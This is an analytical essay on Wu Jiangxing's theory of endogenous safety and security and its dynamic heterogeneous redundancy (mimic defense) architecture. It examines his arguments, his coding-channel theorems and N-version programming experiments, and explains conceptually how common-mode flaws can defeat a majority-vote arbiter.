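# Wu Jiangxing's theory of endogenous safety and security and generalized robust control

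## What is endogenous security, and why does Wu say vulnerabilities cannot be eliminated?

Endogenous safety and security (网络空间内生安全) is a theory of computer security that the Chinese engineer Wu Jiangxing has developed since about 2013. Wu claims that all hardware and software has flaws or hidden functions that nobody can completely remove. He concludes that protection has to come from a system's own structure, because tools added later will have flaws too. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from attackers), and Wu wants the same structure to provide both. His working principle, which he calls generalized robust control, is to keep a system's function within set limits whether the disturbance is a random fault, noise on a line or a deliberate attack.

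A vulnerability is a mistake in design or code that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner did not intend. A backdoor is a way into a system that somebody added on purpose and hid from the user. When a manufacturer learns of a vulnerability, it usually issues a patch, which is corrected software for users to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the manufacturer does, so no patch exists yet. Most everyday defense depends on somebody finding the flaw in time or recognizing the attack, but Wu is concerned with flaws that nobody on the defending side has found.

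### From a telephone exchange to a general theory

Wu directs China's National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological R&D Center in Zhengzhou and has been a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering since 2003. According to a newspaper profile by 张 (2024), *科技创新，弯道超车不如换道冲锋*, he joined the army at sixteen, first worked with computers as a data-entry clerk, and taught himself to repair them. He became known for the 1991 HJD04, China's first large digital telephone exchange. He adapted it from his design for a fast computer after the state cancelled that project. 张 describes the exchange as achieving first-rate performance with third-rate hardware and second-rate workmanship, and Wu now promises something similar for security.

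The word "mimic" in Wu's work comes from the mimic octopus, which changes its shape and coloring to imitate other animals. In September 2013, his team finished a prototype "mimic computer" that rearranges its own structure to suit the task. Prompted by an article from abroad, Wu then applied the idea to security and developed mimic defense, which runs several different versions of a program, compares their outputs and keeps changing the versions in use.

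The titles of Wu's books show mimic defense becoming one case of a broader theory. In 2017 he published *Introduction to Cyberspace Mimic Defense* in Chinese. His 2018 Chinese book kept the principle of mimic defense in the main title and put "endogenous safety-security and generalized robust control" in the subtitle. The English volume, which Springer published in December 2019 with a 2020 copyright date, kept that order. Later in 2020, Wu reversed it in a two-volume Chinese work, with endogenous safety and security as the title and "mimic defense" in the subtitle. The journal *Engineering* received his English summary of the broader theory, *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, in April 2020 and printed it in August 2022. Two papers in the Chinese-language journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis* (中国科学: 信息科学) appeared in February and October 2022.

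In *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, published in *Engineering*, Wu (2022) explicitly demotes mimic defense, calling it a successful application of the endogenous mechanism. He adds that dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), the architecture behind it, is only one type of such mechanism. This makes the theory harder to refute than mimic defense was. If somebody broke every mimic-defense product on the market, Wu could still say that a better endogenous mechanism had yet to be found.

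### The three paradigms Wu wants to replace

*Development paradigms of cyberspace endogenous safety and security* (February 2022) sorts earlier work into three paradigms, which Ji, Wu and colleagues summarize in *Discussion on a new paradigm of endogenous security towards 6G networks* (2022). One is functional safety through redundancy and voting, in which engineers install several units that do the same job and use the majority result. Another is encryption, authentication and authorization, which control who may read or do what. The third is detection and analysis, which began with removing viruses and Trojans (malicious programs that pose as harmless ones), then grew to include finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and later recognizing and blocking attackers' behavior. According to Ji and colleagues, none of the three can deal with an attack when the defender has no prior knowledge of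 either the attack or the flaw it exploits.

Wu (2022) details these complaints in *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace*. Reliability engineering assumes that parts fail at random, so that probabilities apply. A networked machine may meet a reliability target of 99.999999 percent as long as attacks fail, but Wu argues that the figure is meaningless once one succeeds. Encryption can be mathematically sound even when the computer running it is insecure, and detection works only if the defender knows what to look for.

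These are fair complaints, but the three categories leave out some defenses. Moving target defense, which keeps shuffling a system's addresses, data or instructions so that an attacker cannot rely on them, needs no prior knowledge of the attack and doesn't fit well into any of the three. Wu treats it separately, objecting that attacks still get through and that constant shuffling slows the system down. A bigger omission is prevention, which includes programming languages that make whole classes of error impossible and mathematical proofs that a program is correct. These methods try to keep flaws from arising, rather than detect attacks or repair flaws, and Wu says that this cannot fully succeed.

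### What counts as an endogenous security problem

"Endogenous" means arising from within. Ji and colleagues reserve the word for factors inseparable from the system, as opposed to parts built in or embedded. Both problems and protections can be endogenous. Wu compares endogenous protection to a triangle, whose geometry makes it rigid without a brace.

In the *Engineering* paper, Wu defines endogenous security problems in two senses. In the narrow sense, they are any unexpected functions that hardware or software has besides its designed one, such as side effects, vulnerabilities and natural failures. The general sense adds whatever designers deliberately hide from the end user, including backdoors, traps and any other undeclared functions. Wu calls all of these "dark functions". One of his examples is techniques that find patterns in large data sets, which will find false ones if somebody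 pollutes the data. Another is blockchain, a shared ledger that trusts the majority of its participants, which is exposed if more than 51 percent of them run the same flawed product.

Whether a program has a side effect depends only on the program, but whether it has a hidden function also depends on what the maker has told the user. An undocumented maintenance port falls under the general definition only until the manual mentions it, even though the device is unchanged and an attacker can use the port just as easily.

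Wu and co-authors later listed four features of such problems in *内生安全赋能网络弹性的构想、方法与策略* (邬, 邹 and colleagues, 2023; 邬 is Wu's surname). First, the problem is among the known or unknown effects of the system's basic function. Second, it is the negative side of the same structure, so engineering can reduce its influence but never remove it. Third, it is an internal cause that normally needs an outside trigger before it does harm. Fourth, the protective function comes from the same structure as the problem.

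I would be wary of the second feature — no: 

wariness is too mild, because it settles by definition what needs an argument. Take a buffer overflow, a common error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A programmer who adds a length check removes the overflow, and the program does its job as before. Either the overflow was never endogenous in the strict sense, or endogenous problems are sometimes removable.

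### Four grounds, and what each supports

Wu's most general argument draws on Hegel, whom he quotes as saying that "contradiction is the root of all movements and vitality." Wu infers that every function comes with a dark side. Citing a Chinese textbook of dialectical materialism, Wu and colleagues restate this in logical terms, saying that neither nature nor engineering contains an "if and only if" function, one that does its job and nothing else. This is reasonable as an observation about artifacts. A processor gives off heat and takes a measurable time over each task, whatever its designers wanted. But a side effect is not necessarily a vulnerability, and nothing in Hegel shows that side effects must lead to vulnerabilities. Evidence also cannot refute the argument, since anyone who holds it can say that a system with no known flaws has hidden ones.

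Code size is a much better reason to think vulnerabilities cannot be eliminated. Wu cites statistical work in which the number of vulnerabilities rises roughly in proportion to the amount of code, and he notes that a modern car runs on tens or even hundreds of millions of lines. Suppose flaws occur independently with density *d* per line in a program of *L* lines. The expected number of flaws is *dL*, and the chance of having none is about e^(−*dL*). At one flaw per million lines, far better than ordinary software, a program of 100 million lines has 100 expected flaws and practically no chance of having none. At the same density, a program of 10,000 lines has a 99 percent chance of being flawless. The proportionality therefore supports Wu's claim for large systems but gives little reason to think small ones must contain flaws. The density also depends on the language, the tools and the care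 of the programmers.

The supply-chain argument concerns backdoors. Wu says the chains of design, tools, production, support and service have all grown longer and that each offers places to hide a backdoor. He thinks it is almost impossible for one country to control them all. Tools are the most troublesome of these. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. This supports the claim that a buyer cannot rule out backdoors, but it does not make them inevitable, because somebody has to decide to plant each one.

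Wu and colleagues argue that the American export rules of May 2022 on vulnerability information are meant to cut China off from shared knowledge of flaws. They recommend endogenous security to make Chinese products less dependent on that knowledge. A defense that doesn't need a list of known flaws is more useful to a country that expects to lose access to the list. This explains some of the theory's appeal in China, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

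Wu's last reason is that nobody can check complex code completely. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and a machine with a single megabyte of memory has more than 2 to the power of eight million possible states. Wu adds that every vulnerability can in principle be discovered, but when, where and by whom is a matter of chance, so a system that looks safe today may not look safe tomorrow. He borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, and classes undiscovered flaws as uncertainty. The claim about discovery weakens his case a little, because if every flaw is eventually found, patching would eventually remove all the flaws from a program that never changes. In practice, programs do change and patches introduce new errors, so there are always more flaws to find.

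### Impossible in theory, or impossible for now?

Wu's papers sometimes claim that complete elimination is impossible and sometimes only that it is not possible yet. In the *Engineering* paper he writes that the problem "cannot be completely eliminated, whether in theory or engineering", and the Chinese abstract, Wu (2022), *网络空间内生安全*, is just as categorical. But in the same paper he writes that there are "currently" no effective solutions for design flaws. In the paper on functional safety, he writes that science cannot scrutinize complex systems for flaws "at this stage", or for at least the foreseeable future. 邬, 季 and colleagues (2025), in *网络安全战略与方法发展现状、趋势及展望*, drop the time qualifier and state that vulnerabilities and backdoors cannot be completely eliminated.

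If vulnerabilities cannot be eliminated only because of the present stage of technology, that can change as tools improve, and AI systems that search code for flaws are one reason to expect it to. The claim that they can never be eliminated, even in theory, needs a proof, and the lack of a method today is not a proof. Of the four grounds, only the appeal to Hegel is meant to support this stronger claim.

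Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, rules out a universal flaw-checker, but it does not supply the proof missing from Wu's argument. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never returns a wrong balance". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has the property. A particular program may still have a proof of correctness, and programmers can choose to write programs they are able to prove correct.

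In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 microkernel behave as a formal specification requires. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Software checked every step of the proof. Under the proof's assumptions, the code contains no buffer overflows and no other departures from the specification. The effort took about 20 person-years. Later work extended the proof to the machine code for some processors, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

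I think seL4 refutes the strong claim as most readers would understand it, because it is a useful piece of software that is free of implementation flaws relative to a precise specification. Wu could still defend the claim by using "side effect" in the broad sense, since seL4 takes time to run and timing can leak information, but the claim would then no longer be about the kind of flaw that people patch.

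The weaker claim largely holds. A proof covers only what the specification mentions, and the specification may itself be wrong. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, made public in January 2018, let programs read secrets through side effects of how processors speed up their work, which a proof about C code does not cover. The software in a car with 100 million lines of code is also more than ten thousand times the size of seL4. Wu's architecture depends only on the claim that large systems will go on containing flaws their owners do not know about, and many others agree with him on this. Wu and colleagues cite a 2010 report from MITRE, an American research organization, that called complete protection unrealistic and warned of a false sense of security.

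### The flaws of added protection

If the flaws remain, the usual response is to surround the system with firewalls, scanners and monitors. Wu asks whether these added components are themselves secure, which he calls the "soul question", and applies it to several popular approaches. Trusted computing checks each layer of a machine against a root that it assumes is trustworthy, but someone has to vouch for that root. Zero-trust systems verify every request, but the computers that verify them may have flaws that let an attacker bypass the checks. Patches have the same weakness, since nobody can guarantee that a repair does not introduce a new fault.

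The clearest case is from July 2024, when a faulty update to a security product from the American company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Wu and colleagues cite it as a warning about how far one failure can spread. No attacker was involved. The security software had deep access to the machines it protected, so a defect in it was enough to crash them.

The soul question shows only that added protection introduces new flaws. A firewall that stops a thousand attacks and introduces one weakness may still be well worth having. Wu does not reject such tools, and he expects them to multiply the benefit when they run inside a DHR system. The question also applies to his own design. The arbiter that compares outputs and the controller that replaces suspect components are also hardware and software, so by his own argument they have dark functions too.

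## How is generalized robust control meant to make a system of flawed parts safe?

A car's cruise control measures the speed, subtracts it from the speed the driver has chosen, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. A hill, a headwind and a heavy trailer all slow the car, and the cruise control corrects for each in the same way, without information about the cause. Engineers call a controller robust if it keeps its output within set limits for every disturbance up to a stated size, including ones nobody measured beforehand. *Refined Anti-disturbance Control* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls resistance to disturbance a basic theme of control science and warns that designers easily overlook its drawbacks.

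Wu wants computers to correct errors regardless of their cause, as cruise control does, and his term "generalized uncertain disturbances" covers noise, faults and attacks alike. This is harder for a computer because a car has a speedometer, while nobody knows the right answer to most server requests in advance. Wu's design therefore has several differently built machines work out the answer and treats any disagreement between them as the error signal.

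The second difficulty is the size of the disturbance. Robust control already plans for the worst case within a bound, so a clever opponent is not in itself a new problem. But nobody can quantify the cleverest attack the way an engineer can quantify the steepest hill. Wu therefore limits how many machines a disturbance can push into the same error at once.

### Why Wu merges safety with security

Functional safety is the part of a device's safety that depends on it responding correctly to its inputs. Wu's "generalized functional safety" extends this to cover attacks. Under Wu's definition, a structure has this property if it keeps a function within a quantifiable safety margin under random disturbances and keeps that function reliable when somebody attacks through the system's own vulnerabilities or backdoors.

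His main example is the car. The international standard ISO 26262, issued in 2011, aims to reduce the risk from failures in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems to an acceptable level. According to figures Wu cites, cybersecurity incidents involving cars rose nearly eightfold between 2016 and 2020. An attacker can breach a driver's privacy by stealing an address, or kill the driver by taking over the steering. A wrong steering command does the same damage whether it comes from a failed chip or an attacker. *智能网联汽车一体化安全问题与内生安全* (2024), a paper on connected cars, adds data security as a third concern that engineers can no longer separate from functional safety and cybersecurity.

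Wu also argues that separate remedies for safety and security interfere with each other. For example, security engineers want a patch installed within days, while safety engineers have certified one exact version of the software and have to examine every change to it. A shared structure could make the patch less urgent, though it would not end that conflict.

### The relatively correct axiom

Wu bases the comparison of outputs on what he calls the "relatively correct axiom". Everyone has shortcomings, but when people do the same task independently, it is extremely rare for most of them to make exactly the same mistake in the same place at the same time. He requires that each worker usually get the task right and that the workers not collude. Wu sees the same idea behind majority rule in democracies, and it is close to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The claim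 is not really an axiom, since whether it is true depends on the group of workers.

Comparing outputs works better when there are many possible wrong answers, because parts that fail are then less likely to produce exactly the same one. If three clerks add up a long column of figures and all make mistakes, two of them will hardly ever reach the same wrong total. If they can only answer yes or no, any two who are wrong will agree. Comparison is therefore much better at revealing errors in a server that returns whole pages than in a lock that can only open or stay shut.

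The ban on collusion is also harder to satisfy with software than it looks, because two programs may contain the same borrowed library, and a flaw in it can produce the same wrong result in both. Attackers will look for this kind of flaw, whereas random faults are not targeted.

Wu says a group of machines can fail in two ways. In a differential-mode failure, the outputs disagree, so comparing them shows that something is wrong. In a common-mode failure, several machines give the same wrong output and may outvote the others. The defender does not have to know what the flaw is in either case. Wu describes this as turning an "unknown unknown" into a "known unknown", because the designer can now ask how often a flaw will produce a wrong majority.

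### Why a fixed set of versions is not enough

According to Wu, engineers first applied the axiom in flight controllers in the 1970s. Ordinary redundancy helps when a part breaks but not when the design is wrong, because every copy has the same error. Dissimilar redundancy instead uses computers of different designs. The Boeing 777, in service since 1995, runs its flight-control software on three different makes of processor. Wu thinks this works well against unknown design errors, but he says that keeping the versions independent requires expensive "back-to-back" management.

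Wu does not think that comparing the answers of a fixed set of versions works for long against people, because an attacker, unlike bad weather, learns from every attempt. What the attacker learns stays true as long as the set is unchanged, and Wu calls such experience "inheritable". The attacker can take over one version without changing its answers, so that the comparison shows nothing, then work on the next and use them only once they form a majority. In terms Wu borrows from information theory, the attacker's uncertainty about the system can only fall. Wu's remedy is to keep changing the set, which is the "dynamic" part of dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR).

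### The DHR loop, step by step

Wu calls the parallel components executors. They all do the same job but differ in how somebody built them. The loop runs as follows.

1. Engineers prepare a pool of *M* executors. 邬, 邹 and colleagues suggest varying the processor (Intel-type, ARM or Chinese designs), the operating system and the virtualization software, which lets one physical machine act as several.
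2. A controller puts *n* of them to work, with *n* normally smaller than *M*. A pool of six gives 20 possible sets of three.
3. An input agent sends a copy of each request to all *n* executors. Wu wants as little synchronization between them as possible, so that an attacker cannot easily time the same error in several at once.
4. The arbiter compares the outputs under some policy, such as a simple majority. If enough of them agree, an output agent releases the agreed answer.
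5. If an output differs, the controller replaces the executor that produced it with another from the pool, or cleans it, for example by restoring it from a sound copy. If no answer satisfies the policy, the arbiter can also change the policy.
6. The loop repeats until enough outputs agree. An outside command can also force a replacement when there has been no disagreement.

Wu writes that the loop stops only when enough correct outputs appear. But the arbiter only checks whether outputs agree, so the scheme can fail when enough of them are wrong in the same way.

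The designer has to decide which differences between outputs the arbiter should ignore. Two servers may send the same page with different timestamps or session numbers, and a literal comparison would count that as a failure. An arbiter that ignores too few differences raises constant false alarms, and one that ignores too many can let an attacker hide a change. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), a survey of the field, simple voting suits discrete outputs with one right answer but has trouble with images or free text.

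### One attack on a three-version web server

A water company's website, for example, might show customers their bills and the bank account to pay into. Three executors run the site on different web-server programs and operating systems. A uses Apache on Linux, B uses Microsoft's IIS on Windows, and C uses nginx on FreeBSD. Three more, D, E and F, wait in the pool. This mixture is realistic, as the prototype in *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) used Apache on Linux and IIS on Windows. It also took some replicas offline to refresh them while others kept serving.

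An attacker finds a memory error in Apache and sends a request that makes A put a different bank account on the bill. B and C do not have the error, so they reject the malformed request and return an error message. Because two of the three outputs agree, the arbiter releases the error message. The controller takes A offline, brings in D and restores A from a clean copy. Ji and colleagues diagram the same sequence for three executors, with a standby replacing the one that disagrees. This response requires no diagnosis, and would have been the same if A had a faulty memory chip. The attacker sees only an error message and cannot easily tell which version failed.

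Restoring A removes the intruder but not the memory error, which the clean copy also contains. When A returns to service, the same request will compromise it again, and the other two will have to outvote it again. This can continue until somebody patches Apache.

Now suppose that A and B use the same library to read uploaded images, and that a flaw in it lets the attacker make both produce the same false bill. The arbiter again finds two against one, but this time the two are wrong, so it releases the false bill, which Wu calls a "common-mode escape", and reports C, the only executor that worked properly, as the suspect. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice*: a majority vote among 2*l* + 1 executors fails when *l* + 1 of them fail together, which means two out of three or three out of five.

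### Why Wu says a successful attack would not last

Wu argues that the escape in the second case is unstable. C's output still differs, so the arbiter starts the loop, which changes the set of executors. How long the escape lasts then depends only on how the loop works and how fast it converges. If all three executors had produced the same false bill, the arbiter would have detected no difference, and only a forced replacement could have ended the escape.

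The water company's case shows that this argument needs another condition. Suppose the controller replaces only the executor in the minority. It removes C and brings in D, whose output also differs from those of A and B, so it removes D as well. The false majority stays in place while the controller replaces one sound executor with another. To end the escape, the controller has to replace members of the majority too, for example by drawing a new set. Only four of the 20 possible sets contain both A and B, so a random draw would probably end the escape. Wu's design allows for this, since outside commands can replace any or all of the executors. But the instability then comes from a well-chosen replacement schedule, and a DHR system with a bad schedule may not have it.

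Fu and colleagues criticize existing schedules on similar grounds. The executors in each set may share few vulnerabilities, but the same few may persist from one set to the next, and an attacker who exploits one of those will survive the change. The scheduler Fu and colleagues propose chooses each replacement based on where the previous set was vulnerable.

Wu has other reasons to expect attacks to fail or stop working. The attacker must get the same wrong output from executors that do not run in step. Each executor can carry different extra protection, such as a firewall in one and a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running suspect code) in another, so that the same flaw needs a different attack in each. 邬, 邹 and colleagues argue that because the set of executors keeps changing, attackers cannot identify their target, judge the effect of an attempt, build on past attempts or recreate the conditions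 in which an attack succeeded. In the *Engineering* paper, Wu concludes that an escape "may only occur once", although he accepts that DHR cannot rule escapes out.

If a router misdirects traffic for ten seconds, the network recovers, but an attacker who uses those ten seconds to transfer money, open a valve or copy a secret key needs to succeed only once. The promise of a short escape is therefore most useful for continuous services whose errors are reversible.

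Changing the set is also meant to save money. Wu accepts that common-mode escape would be impossible in theory if the executors had nothing in common, but he says engineers can only approach this through dissimilar redundancy, which is expensive to design and maintain. By replacing executors in time, he hopes to use versions that are less different and share some flaws. He puts the extra cost at under 20 percent of the price of commercial high-reliability products of the same type, so the figure is little help in estimating what DHR would add to the cost of an ordinary server.

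### Moving targets, zero trust and trusted computing

*拟态防御架构设计方法研究进展*, a review of mimic defense design, sorts defenses by which of three properties they combine: change over time, variety and redundancy. Moving target defense combines change with variety, and dissimilar redundancy combines variety with redundancy. DHR is meant to have all three. Redundancy matters because a moving target defense normally has only one version answering at a time, so if an attack gets through, there is no second answer to compare with the false one.

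Zero trust controls who may make a request, while DHR checks whether the system's answer is right, regardless of who asked. In the version of zero trust from the American standards institute NIST, a control unit checks the user's identity, a policy component decides whether to allow access, and the system keeps reassessing the user during the session. Zero trust and DHR can work together, though Wu, Ji and colleagues criticize zero trust for its complexity and cost, the burden that repeated checks place on users, and the privacy problems of constant monitoring.

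Trusted computing checks each layer of a system against a known good state, so it would detect if the water company's Apache were replaced with a doctored copy. But it would accept the genuine Apache with its memory error. DHR has an advantage here because the other executors can outvote the result of the error.

*Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* says that endogenous security, unlike trusted computing, does not rely on fixed trusted components. But the survey also says that DHR assumes a trustworthy arbiter and scheduler. Both must run in protected hardware or consist of formally verified modules, and the survey describes a compromised arbiter as a catastrophic failure. It also assumes that executors fresh from the pool contain no targeted malicious code. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's claim that DHR can work with contaminated parts,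 since a backdoor installed at the factory would also be in the replacement copy.

This partly answers Wu's "soul question" about his own arbiter. DHR still needs a part that nobody can subvert, but that part can be far smaller than the system it protects. If the arbiter only compares short, well-defined outputs, engineers could plausibly prove it correct, as they did with the seL4 microkernel. The proof gets harder the more the arbiter has to interpret, as when it compares whole web pages.

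### The limits Wu concedes

Wu does not claim that DHR stops every attack. If the attacker logs in to the water company's site with a customer's stolen password, A, B and C all find it valid and show the customer's account. All three have worked correctly, so their outputs match and comparing them does not reveal the attack. A stolen certificate, the digital credential that proves a machine's identity, has the same effect. Wu says that DHR needs encryption and authentication to guard this "front door".

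The comparison also fails to detect flaws in the protocol, the agreed rules by which machines exchange messages, because every executor must follow the same rules to do the same job. If the rules let an attacker replay an old payment order, three executors that follow them correctly will all accept it.

The third exception is application software that runs on every executor. The water company probably wrote its billing program once and installed it on A, B and C. If the program lets customers see a neighbor's bill by changing a number in the web address, all three will show it. Wu concedes that DHR in theory does not help when such a flaw works regardless of the executor and the damage stays within the application. This is a large exception for websites. OWASP, a nonprofit security organization, ranked failures to enforce limits on what users may see or do first among web-application risks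 in 2021, and many of them are mistakes in the application's own logic. Wu advises developing methods to detect and block these flaws in time, which is the kind of defense he set out to do without.

The water company could have several teams write the billing program separately, but it would then pay for dissimilar redundancy again. 邬, 邹 and colleagues recommend placing only the few most important functions inside the protected boundary. Even there, comparing outputs does not protect secrets. If the attacker makes executor A copy customer records to an outside address while still producing correct bills, the arbiter receives three matching outputs. Some newer arbiters also monitor each executor's network connections and memory use, which requires a model of normal behavior.

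## Do the mathematics and the tests support Wu's claims?

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how fast a message can travel over a line that garbles part of it. Suppose a wire carries zeros and ones and flips one digit in a hundred at random. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but the message takes three times as long. With repetition alone, the error rate approaches zero only if the speed also approaches zero.

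Shannon proved that better codes exist, but his theorem doesn't show how to build them. Every such line has a capacity, *C*, which for this wire is about 0.92 useful digits per digit sent. At any rate *R* below *C*, some code makes the chance of a wrong message as small as anyone likes, provided the sender encodes the message in long enough blocks. Long blocks help because the share of flipped digits varies less. In a million digits, the number of flips is almost always close to 10,000, so the designer knows roughly how many errors the code must correct, whereas a block of three may have no flips or two. In its basic form, the theorem assumes a memoryless channel, where what happens to earlier digits has no effect on the next one.

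### Wu's two existence theorems

Wu's coding channel theory treats each executor as a channel that takes in a request and returns an answer, which may be wrong. The arbiter acts as the decoder. Wu accepts that Shannon's theorem does not apply directly, because attacks are not random and a compromised machine stays compromised, which gives the channel a memory.

Wu's first theorem applies to executors without memory. It assumes that disturbances arrive at random, that the rate *R* is below the capacity *C*, and that the number of executors, *n*, is "large enough". Under these conditions, for any positive number the designer chooses, there is a set of 2^(*nR*) codewords for which the probability of a wrong output is below that number. Wu argues in the *Engineering* paper that these are the conditions of Shannon's theorem. His first theorem is therefore Shannon's, with *n* executors in place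 of *n* uses of the wire.

The second theorem covers executors with memory. Wu argues that the feedback loop removes the memory by cleaning or replacing suspect executors. The capacity then changes from an initial value to a steady one, and the rate must stay below the capacity at each moment. The other conditions, including random arrival and a large enough number of executors, are the same. Wu gives the full proofs in chapter 15 of his 2020 Chinese book.

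The attacker still remembers which request worked, however, so the second theorem also depends on how different the replacement executors are.

### Three executors are not a large number

A DHR system usually runs three to five executors, and neither theorem specifies how many are enough. All the executors also receive the same request, so the only code available is repetition, the method Shannon improved on. For a yes-or-no answer, there are two codewords, "all yes" and "all no", and the rate is 1/*n*. With three executors that each err once in a hundred requests, the rate is 0.33 and the capacity is 0.92. The rate is well below capacity, as the condition requires, but the designer can't calculate the error probability for three executors from that.

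Ordinary probability supports Wu's claims. If three executors fail independently, each with probability *p* = 0.01, and any two failures produce the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.0003. That is less than a thirtieth of the failure probability of a single executor.

Now suppose that a tenth of each executor's failures are shared by all three, perhaps because of a common library, and that the rest are independent. All three then fail together with a probability of 0.001, and the vote goes wrong with a probability of about 0.0012, four times as often as before.

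| Probability of a wrong output | One executor | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| A tenth of failures shared by all | 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

If executors fail independently, going from three to five cuts the system's probability of failure by a factor of thirty. Shared failures remove most of that gain, because they keep the probability at 0.001 or higher however many executors are added. The theorems' conclusion that the error can be made arbitrarily small therefore depends on independence. The example also favors DHR by assuming that only one request in a thousand triggers the shared flaw, whereas an attacker who knows of the flaw would trigger it deliberately.

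### Can an attacker count as random noise?

In his paper on functional safety, Wu claims that DHR with feedback lets engineers "normalize" cyberattacks to the random-noise model and so apply existing reliability engineering methods. The attacker still chooses the attack, but the controller's choice of executors makes the result random. In Wu's model, attacks arrive at a certain rate, and with probability *p* the controller deploys an executor whose error would differ from the others'.

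In 1960 David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian studied communication channels that an opponent can alter from one symbol to the next. Reliable communication may still be possible if the sender and receiver pick their code at random and the opponent cannot see the choice. But the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which they can communicate reliably, then depends on the worst interference the opponent can produce, so the designer has to know what the opponent can do. Wu's theorems assume from the start that attacks arrive at random, and they include no such worst case. Working one out for a web server would require a list of every possible attack, which nobody has.

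The theory's defenders concede much of this. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security*, the 2026 survey, describes the evidence for DHR as mainly experimental and probabilistic. A strict bound against an attacker with unlimited resources, or with partial knowledge of the schedule, remains an open problem. The survey's threat model assumes an attacker who needs time to compromise each executor in turn, so it excludes a single request that exploits a flaw in a library that two of them share. *From perfect secrecy to perfect safety & security* (Jin, Hu and Wu, 2023) takes a cryptographic approach instead, starting from what it calls a conjecture.

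### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers have argued about independence since long before DHR. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the programs' outputs. Early advocates assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

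Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defense problem, which was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on one million more. Six never failed, and 23 in all were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

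But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities failed on the same tests. Knight and Leveson attributed some of the shared failures to gaps in the programmers' knowledge. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

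Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students replied that more careful development could preserve independence. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that N-version programming never works. They also counted tests on which two programs failed in different ways, which an arbiter would detect.

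Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The systems wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. They drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, and the two circles are not always the same.

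Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues see this as strong support for the method. The gain is real, but if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once in the whole million. Voting removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones, as in the example above.

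This matters for the "relatively correct axiom" because Wu makes independent work one of its conditions. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli rejected independence as an axiom for software and argued that no experiment could establish it at the reliability that aircraft need. Testing alone would take on the order of a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Wu's promise that designers can quantify and verify the safety of a DHR system faces the same problem whenever the target is that strict.

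### Wu's reply, and what changing the set can do

Wu replies that the executors can safely share some flaws if the active set keeps changing. Neither experiment tested this claim, but their data give some idea of the extent to which it holds.

On the two worst tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight of the 27 programs failed. If those eight gave the same wrong answer and a controller drew three programs at random for each request, the draw would contain at least two of the eight about 20 percent of the time. A fixed group of three would fail either always or never on such an input, so a random draw does prevent the attacker from being certain of the outcome. But the average chance of failure stays the same, because a fixed group chosen at random is also about 20 percent likely to contain at least two of the eight. An attacker who can repeat the request ten times, against a fresh draw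 each time, has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The defender gets some warning, because in nearly half of the draws exactly one program is wrong, and the arbiter then releases the right answer and raises an alarm. If somebody investigates the alarm and blocks the request, the attacker may never get ten tries. Part of the protection then comes from the detection and repair that Wu wanted to make less necessary. The benefit of changing the set depends on how widely programs in the pool share flaws, which the defender cannot measure for flaws nobody has found.

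### Who checks the arbiter?

Wu's "soul question" also applies to the arbiter and the scheduler, even though DHR has to rely on them. In the example with independent failures, an arbiter that released a wrong answer once in a thousand requests would raise the system's failure rate from 0.0003 to about 0.0013.

The component that manages several versions usually does more than compare their outputs. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) includes among its tasks giving every version the same input, passing messages between versions, synchronizing them, enforcing time limits and voting. DHR adds random scheduling, the cleaning of executors and a store of clean copies. An attacker who corrupts that store can reinfect every executor the controller restores from it.

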